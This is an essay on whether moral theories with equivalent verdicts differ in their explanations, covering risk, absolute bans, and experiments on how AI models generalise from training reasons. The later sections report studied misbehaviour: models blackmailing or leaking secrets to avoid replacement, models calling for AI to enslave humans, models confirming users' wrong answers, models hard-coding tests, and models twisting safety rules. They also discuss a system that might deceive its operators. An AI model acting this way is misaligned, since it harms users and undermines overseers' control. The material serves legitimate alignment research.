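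### One ranking, two limits on risk

The difficult step is choosing the numbers. Suppose you can try to rescue five people, but the attempt might kill a bystander. There are three possible outcomes:

- **A:** the five live and you kill no one.
- **B:** the five die and you kill no one.
- **C:** the five live and you kill one person.

A theory with a constraint against killing ranks A above B and B above C. A strict scale might assign these outcomes utilities of 10, 8 and 0, and a lenient scale 10, 2 and 0. Both scales keep the same order, so they give the same verdict whenever you know each option's outcome.

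Now suppose the attempt leads to C with probability *p* and otherwise to A, while doing nothing is certain to lead to B. On either scale, the attempt's expected utility is

10(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 10 − 10*p*.

You may make the attempt if this is at least as high as the utility of B.

| Scale | Utility of B | Condition for attempting the rescue | Highest permitted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 10 − 10*p* ≥ 8 | 0.2 |
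| Lenient | 2 | 10 − 10*p* ≥ 2 | 0.8 |

If the risk of killing the bystander is 0.5, the strict scale forbids the attempt and the lenient scale requires it. One could set the limit anywhere between 0 and 1 by giving B other values between 0 and 10. The original theory's ranking of A, B and C does not determine which limit is correct.

A deontologist who has a view about cases with larger numbers might use it to choose between the scales. Suppose each death you fail to prevent adds the same number of points. On the strict scale, five such deaths count for 2 points and killing someone counts for 10, so one killing counts as much as 25 such deaths. On the lenient scale, it counts as much as 6.25. The strict scale therefore forbids killing one person to save twenty, while the lenient scale permits it.

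This assumes that one measure of the constraint's strength applies to both certain killings and risks of killing. An absolute ban on killing to save fewer than fifty people, as Frances Kamm suggests, would not supply such a measure. On another possible view, a killing weighs as much as fifty deaths. The two views can agree about every certain killing, but only the second implies a risk limit in the rescue case, of 5/50, or 0.1.

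The theory's explanation of the constraint may also affect the choice. Lazar thinks some breaches of duty are worse if the agent, when acting, thought them more likely, because taking a bigger risk with someone shows more disrespect. To represent this on the strict scale, suppose a killing that results from a risk *p* scores 5(1 − *p*) instead of 0. A certain killing still scores 0, so no verdict about known outcomes changes. The attempt's expected utility becomes (1 − *p*)(10 + 5*p*), and the highest permitted risk rises from 0.2 to about 0.31.

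### Whether duties work like weighted values

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the method of multiplying values by probabilities. He sees no reason to assume that, if lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, raising the chance of a lie expresses a proportional amount of disrespect. On his view, deontological rules apply to types of intentional act. Killing someone, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk are different types, and each can have its own rule.

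Tenenbaum illustrates this with his own poor driving and even worse shooting. A passenger might be more likely to die during a lift in his car than if he fired a few shots at the passenger from ten metres away. Yet only the shooting counts as endangering the passenger in the morally relevant sense. A theory based only on the probability of death and the benefits would leave out this difference.

In another of his examples, three people are drowning in one bay and three in another. A rescuer has a 98% chance of reaching the nearer group in time and a 97% chance of reaching the other. If each life counts as 1, the expected numbers saved are 2.94 and 2.91, so a simple maximizing theory requires her to go to the nearer group. Tenenbaum thinks she may flip a coin to give both groups a fair chance.

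Schroeder objects that a consequentialist model can make some questions seem natural when the original theory gives no reason to ask them. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele ask how a deontologist would rank an act that has an equal chance of fulfilling an obligation and of being morally neutral. Schroeder replies that a Kantian may judge the act by its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts. On this view, the maxim settles whether the act fulfils the obligation, so the Kantian has no such chance to evaluate.

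Schroeder finds a practical example of the danger in health economics. Analysts often compare treatments by adding up their health benefits. They can adjust the totals to reflect how fairly the benefits are distributed, but they usually don't, even though many of them think distribution matters. Schroeder suspects this has made health policy less sensitive to distribution. He still has concerns about Lazar's project, but he considers it more promising than most uses of consequentializing because Lazar gives it a limited purpose and pays attention to deontological commitments.

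Lazar himself thinks a single scale with a maximizing rule is inadequate. He holds that you may divert a trolley from ten people toward two, and that you may save your son instead of saving ten strangers, but that you may not save your son by diverting a trolley toward two people. If one scale measured all these reasons, saving your son would outweigh saving ten people, which would outweigh not killing two. Saving your son should then justify killing two.

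Lazar avoids this result by distinguishing reasons that justify an act from reasons that require it. Under one rule he proposes, you may decline an act with higher expected utility if it would demand an unreasonable sacrifice from you, or if it is better only because it benefits you. He concludes that a maximizing theory cannot represent every plausible moral view that covers risk.

Once a deontologist has settled her verdicts about risk, a consequentializer could try to reproduce those too, by counting the fact that someone took a risk as part of the outcome. Tenenbaum grants that an agent-relative theory might match a deontological one in this way, but he doubts that it would explain the verdicts. A ranking built this way also could not serve Lazar's purpose in consequentializing, because he needs the ranking to help work out verdicts that the original theory has not yet supplied.

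### Absolute bans

If a ban on killing is absolute, no finite utility seems low enough for outcome C. Schroeder describes an absolute ban on lying as giving infinite disvalue to one's own lies. If killing likewise has a utility of minus infinity, the rescue attempt's expected utility is also minus infinity whenever *p* is above zero. A one-in-a-billion risk of killing is then as bad as a certain killing. Almost everything people do carries some risk of killing someone, so the theory would forbid almost everything.

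Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a further problem for absolutists who try to avoid this result. In their main example, as Tarsney describes it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, a skier is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. Your theory requires you to kill a deliberate attacker to save others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who threatens them innocently. You don't know whether the skier realizes what he is doing.

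The ban will almost never apply if it requires certainty that he is innocent, but if it applies whenever he might be innocent, you can almost never defend anyone. The obvious compromise is to forbid the shot when the probability that he is innocent exceeds some threshold, such as 10%.

Suppose two skiers threaten two different groups, and each has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. The threshold allows you to shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so the threshold seems to forbid shooting both. It would be strange if you ought to shoot each skier but ought not to shoot them both, or if you were allowed to shoot them with two bullets but not with one bullet that hit them both.

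Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the objection to any theory that gives some reasons infinitely more weight than others. He argues that such theories are in danger of becoming irrelevant, demanding far too much, or permitting each of two acts while forbidding the two together.

Tarsney tries to show that a threshold need not be arbitrary. Suppose you have a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. Keeping a promise is the best possible result and breaking one is the worst. If you made no promise, going to the game scores 20 and painting scores 5. With a 50% chance that you promised, the options compare as follows:

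| Probability of a result at least this good | Painting | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a promise | 0.5 | 0 |

For each level, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach it, and for some levels it is more likely. Tarsney therefore thinks it would be irrational to choose the game. If the chance that you promised falls to 49%, the game is more likely than painting to score at least 20, and this argument no longer rules it out. The 50% threshold comes from the comparison, so nobody has to choose it. But it is very lax for serious constraints, since a judge should not punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney allows that deontologists may need stricter principles as well.

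Tarsney answers the problem of the two skiers by treating each shot as a separate choice, even if one bullet would hit both skiers. This answer fails if you can only shoot both or neither, because you then have one choice, and its risk is above the threshold. Whether you may fire the bullet would therefore depend on whether you could have shot the skiers separately, which he admits is very counterintuitive.

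Tenenbaum instead accepts that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible as a whole. Suppose he takes his dog to work, where an unknown colleague has an allergy that would be dangerous only if the colleague were stuck in a lift with the dog. One ride with the dog imposes a tiny risk, but if he became the lift operator and kept the dog with him all day, the total risk would be significant. Adopting that policy is a different act from taking one ride, so a different rule can apply to it.

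But dividing a risk into smaller acts does not always make a moral difference. Firing at someone with a six-chamber gun that holds four bullets has about a 67% chance of discharging a bullet. Firing six such guns, each with one bullet, has almost the same chance, 1 − (5/6)⁶. Tenenbaum thinks both are plainly wrong. He has to explain when a series of acts counts as a new type of act, which is harder than adding up probabilities.

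Other deontologists give up absolute bans and use large but finite weights. Tarsney thinks this sacrifices most of what is distinctive about deontology. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, argue that absolutists can answer their critics by using orthodox expected utility theory. All sides might agree that an act that is certain to kill someone is wrong, but because they explain the ban differently, they treat a small risk of killing differently.

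### Changing one's mind about respect

Someone's explanation of rightness can also affect their verdicts when they change a belief that connects the two. Suppose Owen revises his ranking of deceptions to match Rosa's verdicts in every possible case. He now gives a low rank only to outcomes in which he deceives someone who would object. He thinks he ought to prefer not to cause unwelcome false beliefs, and this preference doesn't depend on any view about respect.

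Rosa still thinks that deception is wrong when it is disrespectful, but she becomes convinced that respect requires letting people form their own beliefs from honest evidence, even if they would enjoy being fooled. She must now refuse to help with the surprise party. Owen can accept her new view of respect and still help, because his ranking does not depend on it.

A different discovery could change Owen's verdicts but not Rosa's. Emet's comparison between good deeds and wrongs might persuade Owen that he has no special reason to avoid deceiving people himself rather than prevent others from doing so. He should then tell one lie to prevent two equally bad lies by others. Rosa can agree that one lie is a better outcome than two, but still refuse to lie because she owes respect to the person she would deceive.

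Whether a discovery changes someone's verdicts depends on how their beliefs support one another, which we can't tell just from knowing that their theory is consequentialist. In Portmore's Kantsequentialism, respect determines how outcomes rank, so Rosa's discovery about respect could change his verdicts too. He and Rosa might instead reach different verdicts if both decided that respect limits how people may act but does not affect which outcomes they should prefer. Portmore's explanation of the constraint would then fail, while Rosa's could survive.

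Someone who thinks only verdicts matter can reply that these changes show only that the theories were never equivalent. Whether this is right depends on what Rosa's theory includes. Suppose her theory is just that disrespectful acts are wrong. If her new view of respect is correct, the theory forbade the party all along, so it was never equivalent to Owen's, and she had misunderstood what it implied. If her new view is mistaken, the theories may still be equivalent, but she is now misapplying hers.

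We could instead include Rosa's original belief about respect in her theory. Then, when she gives up that belief, she adopts a new theory, and her old one remains equivalent to Owen's. The reply is correct that, on either description, equivalent theories never give different verdicts about the same case. But explanations are still relevant to what people will judge. Before Rosa changed her mind, we could not have learned from a complete list of her verdicts about deception that an argument about respect could change them.

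The explanation can matter even before Rosa changes her mind. In a variation on Tarsney's example, you agreed by text to help Petunia while recovering from an operation and taking a strong painkiller. You know what happened, but you are unsure whether a promise made in that state is binding. Tarsney thinks you should treat this moral doubt the same way as doubt about whether you sent the text. Similarly, if Rosa is only fairly confident that respect permits the surprise party, she has a reason for caution that Owen lacks.

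## What AI systems learn from verdicts and from the reasons given for them

Moral theories that agree on every possible case can't disagree about a new one, but an AI system can be trained on only a finite set of examples. How it acts in other cases depends on what it learned from those examples. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have kept the demonstrated behaviour the same, varied the reasons or framing that accompany it, and measured how the resulting systems act in new situations.

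### Two rules that fit the same examples

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first pretrain it on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of the responses they want. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those responses more probable, but it does not specify which feature of an example made the response good.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on maths problems in which the user proposes an answer. In the examples, the assistant praises the user, confirms the answer and then works through the problem. The user is always right, so the data fit both the rule "confirm correct answers" and the rule "confirm whatever the user proposes". These rules give different verdicts when the user is wrong, and the training made the model more likely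 to confirm wrong answers. Lauro Langosco and colleagues named this kind of failure "goal misgeneralization" in 2022.

An earlier approach to ethical machines avoided the problem by supplying every verdict. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents in small grid worlds, where they could represent a moral theory as a function that scores every action in every state. They treated the resulting ordering of actions as the main relevant feature of a theory. A deontological theory and a consequentialist copy with the same scores would therefore produce the same agent. Nobody can write out such a function for every request a language model might receive.

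A model's stated reasons may not be what produces its behaviour. A model that confirms whatever users propose could explain each time that it confirmed the answer because the answer was correct. This explanation would fit everything the model did in training and still be false. Most of the experiments below vary the reasons people put into the training material and then measure what the model does, rather than asking it why.

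### Insecure code written for a class

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known result of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant writes code with security flaws without mentioning them. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

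In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code stayed the same, but the broad misalignment did not appear. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, adds that training on secure code did not produce the misalignment either. It also reports that the misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

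Almost any moral theory would treat the two cases as different acts, because the teacher gets what she asked for and the other user gets a hidden flaw. They are therefore not a clear example of one verdict, "write this code", with two explanations. The control shows that a model can generalize from the apparent purpose of a response as well as from its text. It doesn't show what happens when two people agree that the same act is right but disagree about why.

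In a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the excuse in a general instruction instead of the user's request. They begin each training example with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and remove the instruction when testing the model. In one demonstration, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals.

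Tan and colleagues compared four instructions for the insecure code, and two of them greatly reduced the broad misalignment. One described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, and the other as writing code that often has a subtle error. A placebo with almost the same wording as the second, but no mention of errors, did not have this effect, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. The effect therefore depended on the content of the instruction, not just on the presence of extra text.

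Their explanation is that the instruction makes the training responses less surprising. If the model already predicts flawed code from a malicious assistant, training has less to change, so it pushes the model less toward being malicious in general. They think the request for a security class worked the same way.

This mechanism doesn't require anything like moral understanding. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on capitalized Spanish with the instruction "You are Bob", which worked about as well as mentioning Spanish directly. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. An arbitrary association can thus have some of the same effect as a reason does in the coding experiment.

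The unwanted traits also did not disappear completely. A short instruction about the kind of code the model writes could still bring out misaligned answers. Some of these models may have learned to show the trait only in certain contexts.

Wichers and colleagues tested the same method in four settings:

| Training examples | Model | Instruction added during training | Effect on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
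| Code that passes the visible test by hard-coding its answer | Qwen-2-7B | Write code that works only on that test | Less cheating and more correct solutions |
| Restaurant reviews where a mention of ambiance always goes with a high score | Llama 3 8B | Score reviews that mention ambiance higher | The best instruction restored most of the lost accuracy |
| Maths problems where the user's answer is always right | Gemma 2B | Assume the user is right | Most such instructions reduced agreement with wrong answers |
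| Persuasive but abusive replies | Qwen-2-7B | Write an abusive reply | Four of five instructions reduced harassment |

In the restaurant reviews used for training, a model could get the right score by using either the reviewer's opinion or whether the review mentioned ambiance. The researchers reversed the ambiance pattern in the test reviews, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

Before training, Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour. Instructions that brought it out more strongly usually worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, none of the instructions affected the untrained model, so the measure could not predict which would work. Small changes of wording also mattered: "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond",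 although a person would see little difference between them as reasons.

### One set of preferences, two values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to holding verdicts fixed and varying their explanation. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different model spec, a description of how developers intend a model to behave. Both specs contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one based them on the value of affordable things and the other on attachment to American culture.

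The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The documents describe the two values directly, but models given the documents without the cheese examples showed a weaker effect than models given both. The same examples therefore strengthened a different value in each model, depending on the reason in the documents it had been given earlier.

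Affordability and American culture support the same verdicts about the cheeses but different verdicts about, say, an expensive American car, so they are not deontically equivalent theories. The two models agreed about the cheeses, and the stated reason influenced how each extended its judgments to other cases.

### Explanations compared with more rules

Someone who thinks verdicts are all that matter can accept this result. On this view, a reason is a compact way of conveying many verdicts, and a long enough list of verdicts would work just as well. Li and colleagues tested a similar claim with three specs built around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added many detailed rules. The two longer specs were the same length, and each model received the same amount of training.

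Both additions improved the models' behaviour in situations unlike those in training. The researchers also counted how often models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful act:

| Model | Rules only | More detailed rules | Rules with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Explanations reduced this kind of misuse more than the same amount of additional rules did. A person who knows what a rule is for can recognize when someone is twisting it, and something similar may explain the result. But the comparison covers only one way of writing the explanations and the extra rules, and better-chosen rules might have worked as well.

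The same researchers tested their method on a harder problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The spec included explanations of how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means. After training on the documents and then on simple conversations that followed the spec, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5%, and Qwen3-32B's from 54% to 7%. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

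More examples could partly replace the documents. Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, and at the upper end Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents as with them, if the conversations included reasoning. With the documents, the models needed between 10 and 60 times fewer examples to get a comparable result. This fits the idea that reasons are a shortcut to verdicts. Reasons still matter, because developers always have a limited number of examples.

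### Refusals with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared training the model on right answers alone with training it on right answers that include a justification. They wanted to stop Claude from acting unethically in fictional dilemmas that tested whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

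The team first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always declined the unethical option. This reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction that encouraged careful ethical thinking, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still declined every time, but it now discussed its values and obligations more often. Training on the best of these datasets reduced the rate to about 3%. The researchers found similar results when they limited every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

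In these datasets, the reasoning is the explanation the assistant gives to the user. The researchers had turned off the model's separate internal reasoning. Training on better explanations changed what the model did, but this does not show that the explanations describe what goes on inside it.

The team got the same improvement with about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of data that was less like the tests as with 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. In the new data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The most important step in preparing it was a final revision, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's published principles more closely. Without that revision, the misalignment rate was 19%.

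Besides improving the reasons, the revision may have made the responses more tactful, more specific or more consistent in tone, and the experiment does not separate these changes. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work and that they tested only a limited range of situations.

*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* reported a related result for smaller models in 2025. That study fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B to judge everyday situations or to state a rule of thumb about them. Mistral did better in every setting when training also included the relevant moral foundation, a broad concern such as care or fairness.

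### When the effect fades

Other experiments with training documents have been less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well in fictional scenarios, another on the same number about systems that choose badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

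The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions close to their subject matter, but the effect mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. When the models worked as agents, the average differences between the three versions were not significant.

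The documents included the AI systems' reasons for avoiding the alternative, so a lack of reasons can't explain the result. But OpenAI deliberately did no safety training after training on the documents, and Li and colleagues had found that documents worked much better when combined with fine-tuning on good behaviour. OpenAI's documents also told stories about various AI systems, while Li and colleagues' documents explained the principles that the model itself was supposed to follow.

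That may not be the whole explanation. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's principles, mixed with stories of admirable AI systems, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with only generic fine-tuning afterwards. The improvement from documents also survived reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful responses. But when Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used documents to teach a model compassion for animals, the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. Whether a stated reason has a lasting effect seems to depend on the documents, the model and the later training.

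### Why developers explain their rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how their models should behave, and give reasons for many of their rules. Anthropic wrote *Claude’s Constitution* primarily for Claude and uses it directly in training. It is the final authority on the company's intentions for Claude. Most of it describes considerations for Claude to weigh, because Anthropic wants Claude to act well in situations that fixed rules don't anticipate.

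The constitution also includes hard constraints, things Claude should never do. Anthropic explains its reasoning even for these because it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree". It compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use judgment instead of following rigid checklists.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, and its primary audience is human. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a public document lets people tell whether a surprising response is a mistake or intended, and lets employees, users and policymakers argue about particular rules. If the only instruction were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to criticize, and the model would decide everything else. OpenAI adds that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs between values are right.

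OpenAI also warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave badly in new situations. The maths model that confirmed every answer had this problem. Explicit rules help people detect such a failure by letting them compare the model's behaviour with the text, but they do not guarantee that the model follows the rule its developers intended.

The experiments give some support to Anthropic's approach, although they come largely from researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They also support detailed rules, which did better than bare rules in Li and colleagues' comparison. Explaining a rule also lets people who disagree with it examine the argument for it, a benefit these experiments do not measure.

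### Reasons stated before and after a decision

Models can also generate their own moral reasons. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 trolley problems in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The groups varied in size and in their members' age, gender, fitness and social status. The models either reasoned step by step before choosing or chose first and then explained the choice.

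The researchers used another language model to sort the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. The consequentialist types included saving the most lives and saving those with the most years left, while the deontological types included treating everyone equally and protecting the vulnerable. On a sample, the model's sorting agreed fairly well with that of human annotators.

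They then subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones:

| | Reasons given before choosing | Reasons given after choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share minus deontological share | +0.052 | +0.230 |
| Tendency to save the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.792 | 0.641 |

The first row corresponds to about 53% consequentialist reasons before a choice and 62% after it. On average, reasoning before a choice was less consequentialist than the later explanations, but slightly more than half of it was still consequentialist. Samway and colleagues describe this earlier reasoning as favouring deontology, which was true of many individual models.

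Models that reasoned before choosing gave more deontological reasons but saved the larger group more often. Appeals to equality were associated with saving more people, presumably because someone who counts every life equally has a reason to save five instead of one. The type of reason a model gives is therefore a poor predictor of its choice.

Reasons the model gave before choosing also predicted its choice better than reasons it gave afterwards. Samway and colleagues suggest that the later explanations may satisfy a request for a justification without reflecting how the model decided. They do not claim that the earlier reasoning caused the decision, because other research has found that models do not always base their answers on the reasoning they write out.

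The classification raises a further problem for anyone interested in consequentializing, because a consequentialist and a deontologist can both appeal to equality, as in Dreier's example of the two tax policies. To classify a model's explanation in the philosophical sense, one would have to know whether equality is supposed to make the act right directly or by making the outcome better. Samway and colleagues recognize that their categories overlap and that their version of consequentialism is close to act-utilitarianism.

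Training can make a model describe its behaviour more accurately. *Self-CTRL* (2026) presents a method that rewards agreement between the principles a model reports and its responses. Training on 756 examples improved this agreement, including for kinds of request left out of the training. The method can change the explanation, the behaviour or both. But even if a reported principle matches every response, it may have played no part in producing them.

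A more direct test changes the supposed reason and checks whether the response changes. If a model says it refused a request because the user was a child, for example, researchers can change the user's age and leave everything else the same. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used such edits in *Would This Change Your Answer?* to investigate unexpected behaviour. They also gave AI agents tools for reading a model's internal activity, but the agents predicted the results of the edits no better with these tools than from the transcript alone.

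### Whether a deontological system would be safe

William D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI systems governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe, even though these theories include constraints against killing, deceiving and coercing people. He accepts that deontology has attractions for developers, since it is popular, seems comparatively practical to implement and includes principles against harm. But he argues that following a moral theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and that developers should prefer safety when it conflicts with morality.

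A system with a moderate constraint, which it may break to prevent a catastrophe, might wrongly predict a catastrophe and deceive its operators to prevent it. It would be applying its theory correctly to a false belief. An absolute constraint avoids this danger but brings back the problem of small risks. A constraint against harming people also doesn't by itself require a system to let them correct it or shut it down.

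A defender of deontology can reply that a system that simply maximizes good outcomes would be worse. It might deceive its operators whenever it expected even a small net benefit, while a system with moderate constraints would do so only if it expected a disaster otherwise. This is a reasonable argument for constraints, but it is compatible with D'Alessandro's conclusion, since a system with constraints could be safer than one without them and still not be safe enough.

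Another reply is that developers can choose a better deontological theory. They could add a strict duty to accept human correction, which the system must not break even to prevent a catastrophe. D'Alessandro's argument concerns standard theories, so it doesn't show that such a theory would be unsafe. But developers would add this duty because they want safety, whether or not moral philosophy supports it. Anyone who gives this reply therefore accepts that safety is a separate aim. OpenAI takes a similar view in its account of the Model Spec, which treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and not one its models should pursue autonomously.

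A system that perfectly followed a safe deontological theory would be as safe as one that perfectly followed the theory's consequentialized counterpart. But real systems learn from limited examples and sometimes revise what they have learned, so a theory's explanation of its verdicts could still affect whether a system stays safe in a new situation.

### An experiment with matched verdicts

The experiments so far vary purposes, framings, values or the amount of explanation. None compares two moral theories that agree on every verdict in training and differ only in their explanation of what makes an act right. *MoralReason* (2025) describes models trained toward utilitarian or deontological reasoning and tested on unfamiliar dilemmas. The utilitarian model's score for its own framework rose by 0.757 to 0.964, and the deontological model's rose by 0.450 to 0.657. But the aim was to shift each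 model toward one framework, not to keep their verdicts the same while varying the explanation.

An experiment with matched verdicts could use promises. On a *claim* theory, breaking a promise is wrong because the person who received it has a claim against the person who made it. On a *ranking* theory, it is wrong because people ought to prefer outcomes in which they keep their own promises, and this preference doesn't depend on anyone's claim. Both theories forbid Abe to break his promise in order to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Researchers could proceed as follows:

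1. Write several thousand cases about promises on which both theories give the same verdict. Ask philosophers who favour each theory to check them, and discard any case on which they disagree.
2. Write one set of documents for each explanation, with the same rules, examples and length. Write a third set with more detailed rules instead of an explanation, and a fourth with irrelevant remarks as a placebo.
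3. Train copies of the same model on the different sets, then fine-tune all of them on the same cases with verdicts and no reasons. Repeat the training several times with different random starting points.
4. Check that the models give the same verdicts on new cases of the familiar kind.
5. Ask each model to accept a new premise that matters to only one of the explanations, and see whether its verdict about Abe changes.

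The fourth step is essential. If the models already disagree about ordinary promises, a later difference might come from that disagreement and not from the explanation. The fifth step tests how each model responds to a change in another belief:

| New premise | Expected verdict after the claim explanation | Expected verdict after the ranking explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People have no special reason to prefer keeping their own promises to having others keep theirs | Abe must still keep his promise | Abe should break his promise to prevent two breaches |
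| A promise gives nobody a claim against the person who made it | Abe may break his promise | Abe must still keep his promise |

Using both premises helps show whether the models just go along with any new argument, in which case they would change their verdicts in all four cases. If each model instead changed its verdict only where the table predicts, that would be good evidence that the explanation had affected how it reaches verdicts. Researchers should collect the verdicts without asking for reasons, since a model might otherwise repeat the documents and then choose a verdict that fits them.

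Researchers could also test the models on risky acts, such as making a promise one has a 30% chance of being unable to keep. Neither set of documents should mention risk. The two theories as stated don't settle how much risk is acceptable, so a consistent difference between the models would show that the explanations had led them to answer that question differently.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. If all the models responded alike, the explanations might make no difference, or the models might never have learned them. A separate quiz on the documents would help distinguish these possibilities. The models were also trained on a great deal of moral philosophy during pretraining, and its influence could outweigh that of a few thousand new documents. Repeating the experiment with an invented practice in place of promising would reduce this problem, much as the cheese preferences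 did for Li and colleagues.

Measuring the models' internal activity might eventually show whether the two explanations lead to different processing. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses thousands of examples to identify parts of a model associated with deontological and utilitarian judgments. However, the deontological examples are questions about whether an action is acceptable, while the utilitarian ones are about which of two situations is more pleasant. A method based on them might detect the type of question instead of the moral theory. For the experiment on promises, researchers would need to ask both models an identically worded question.
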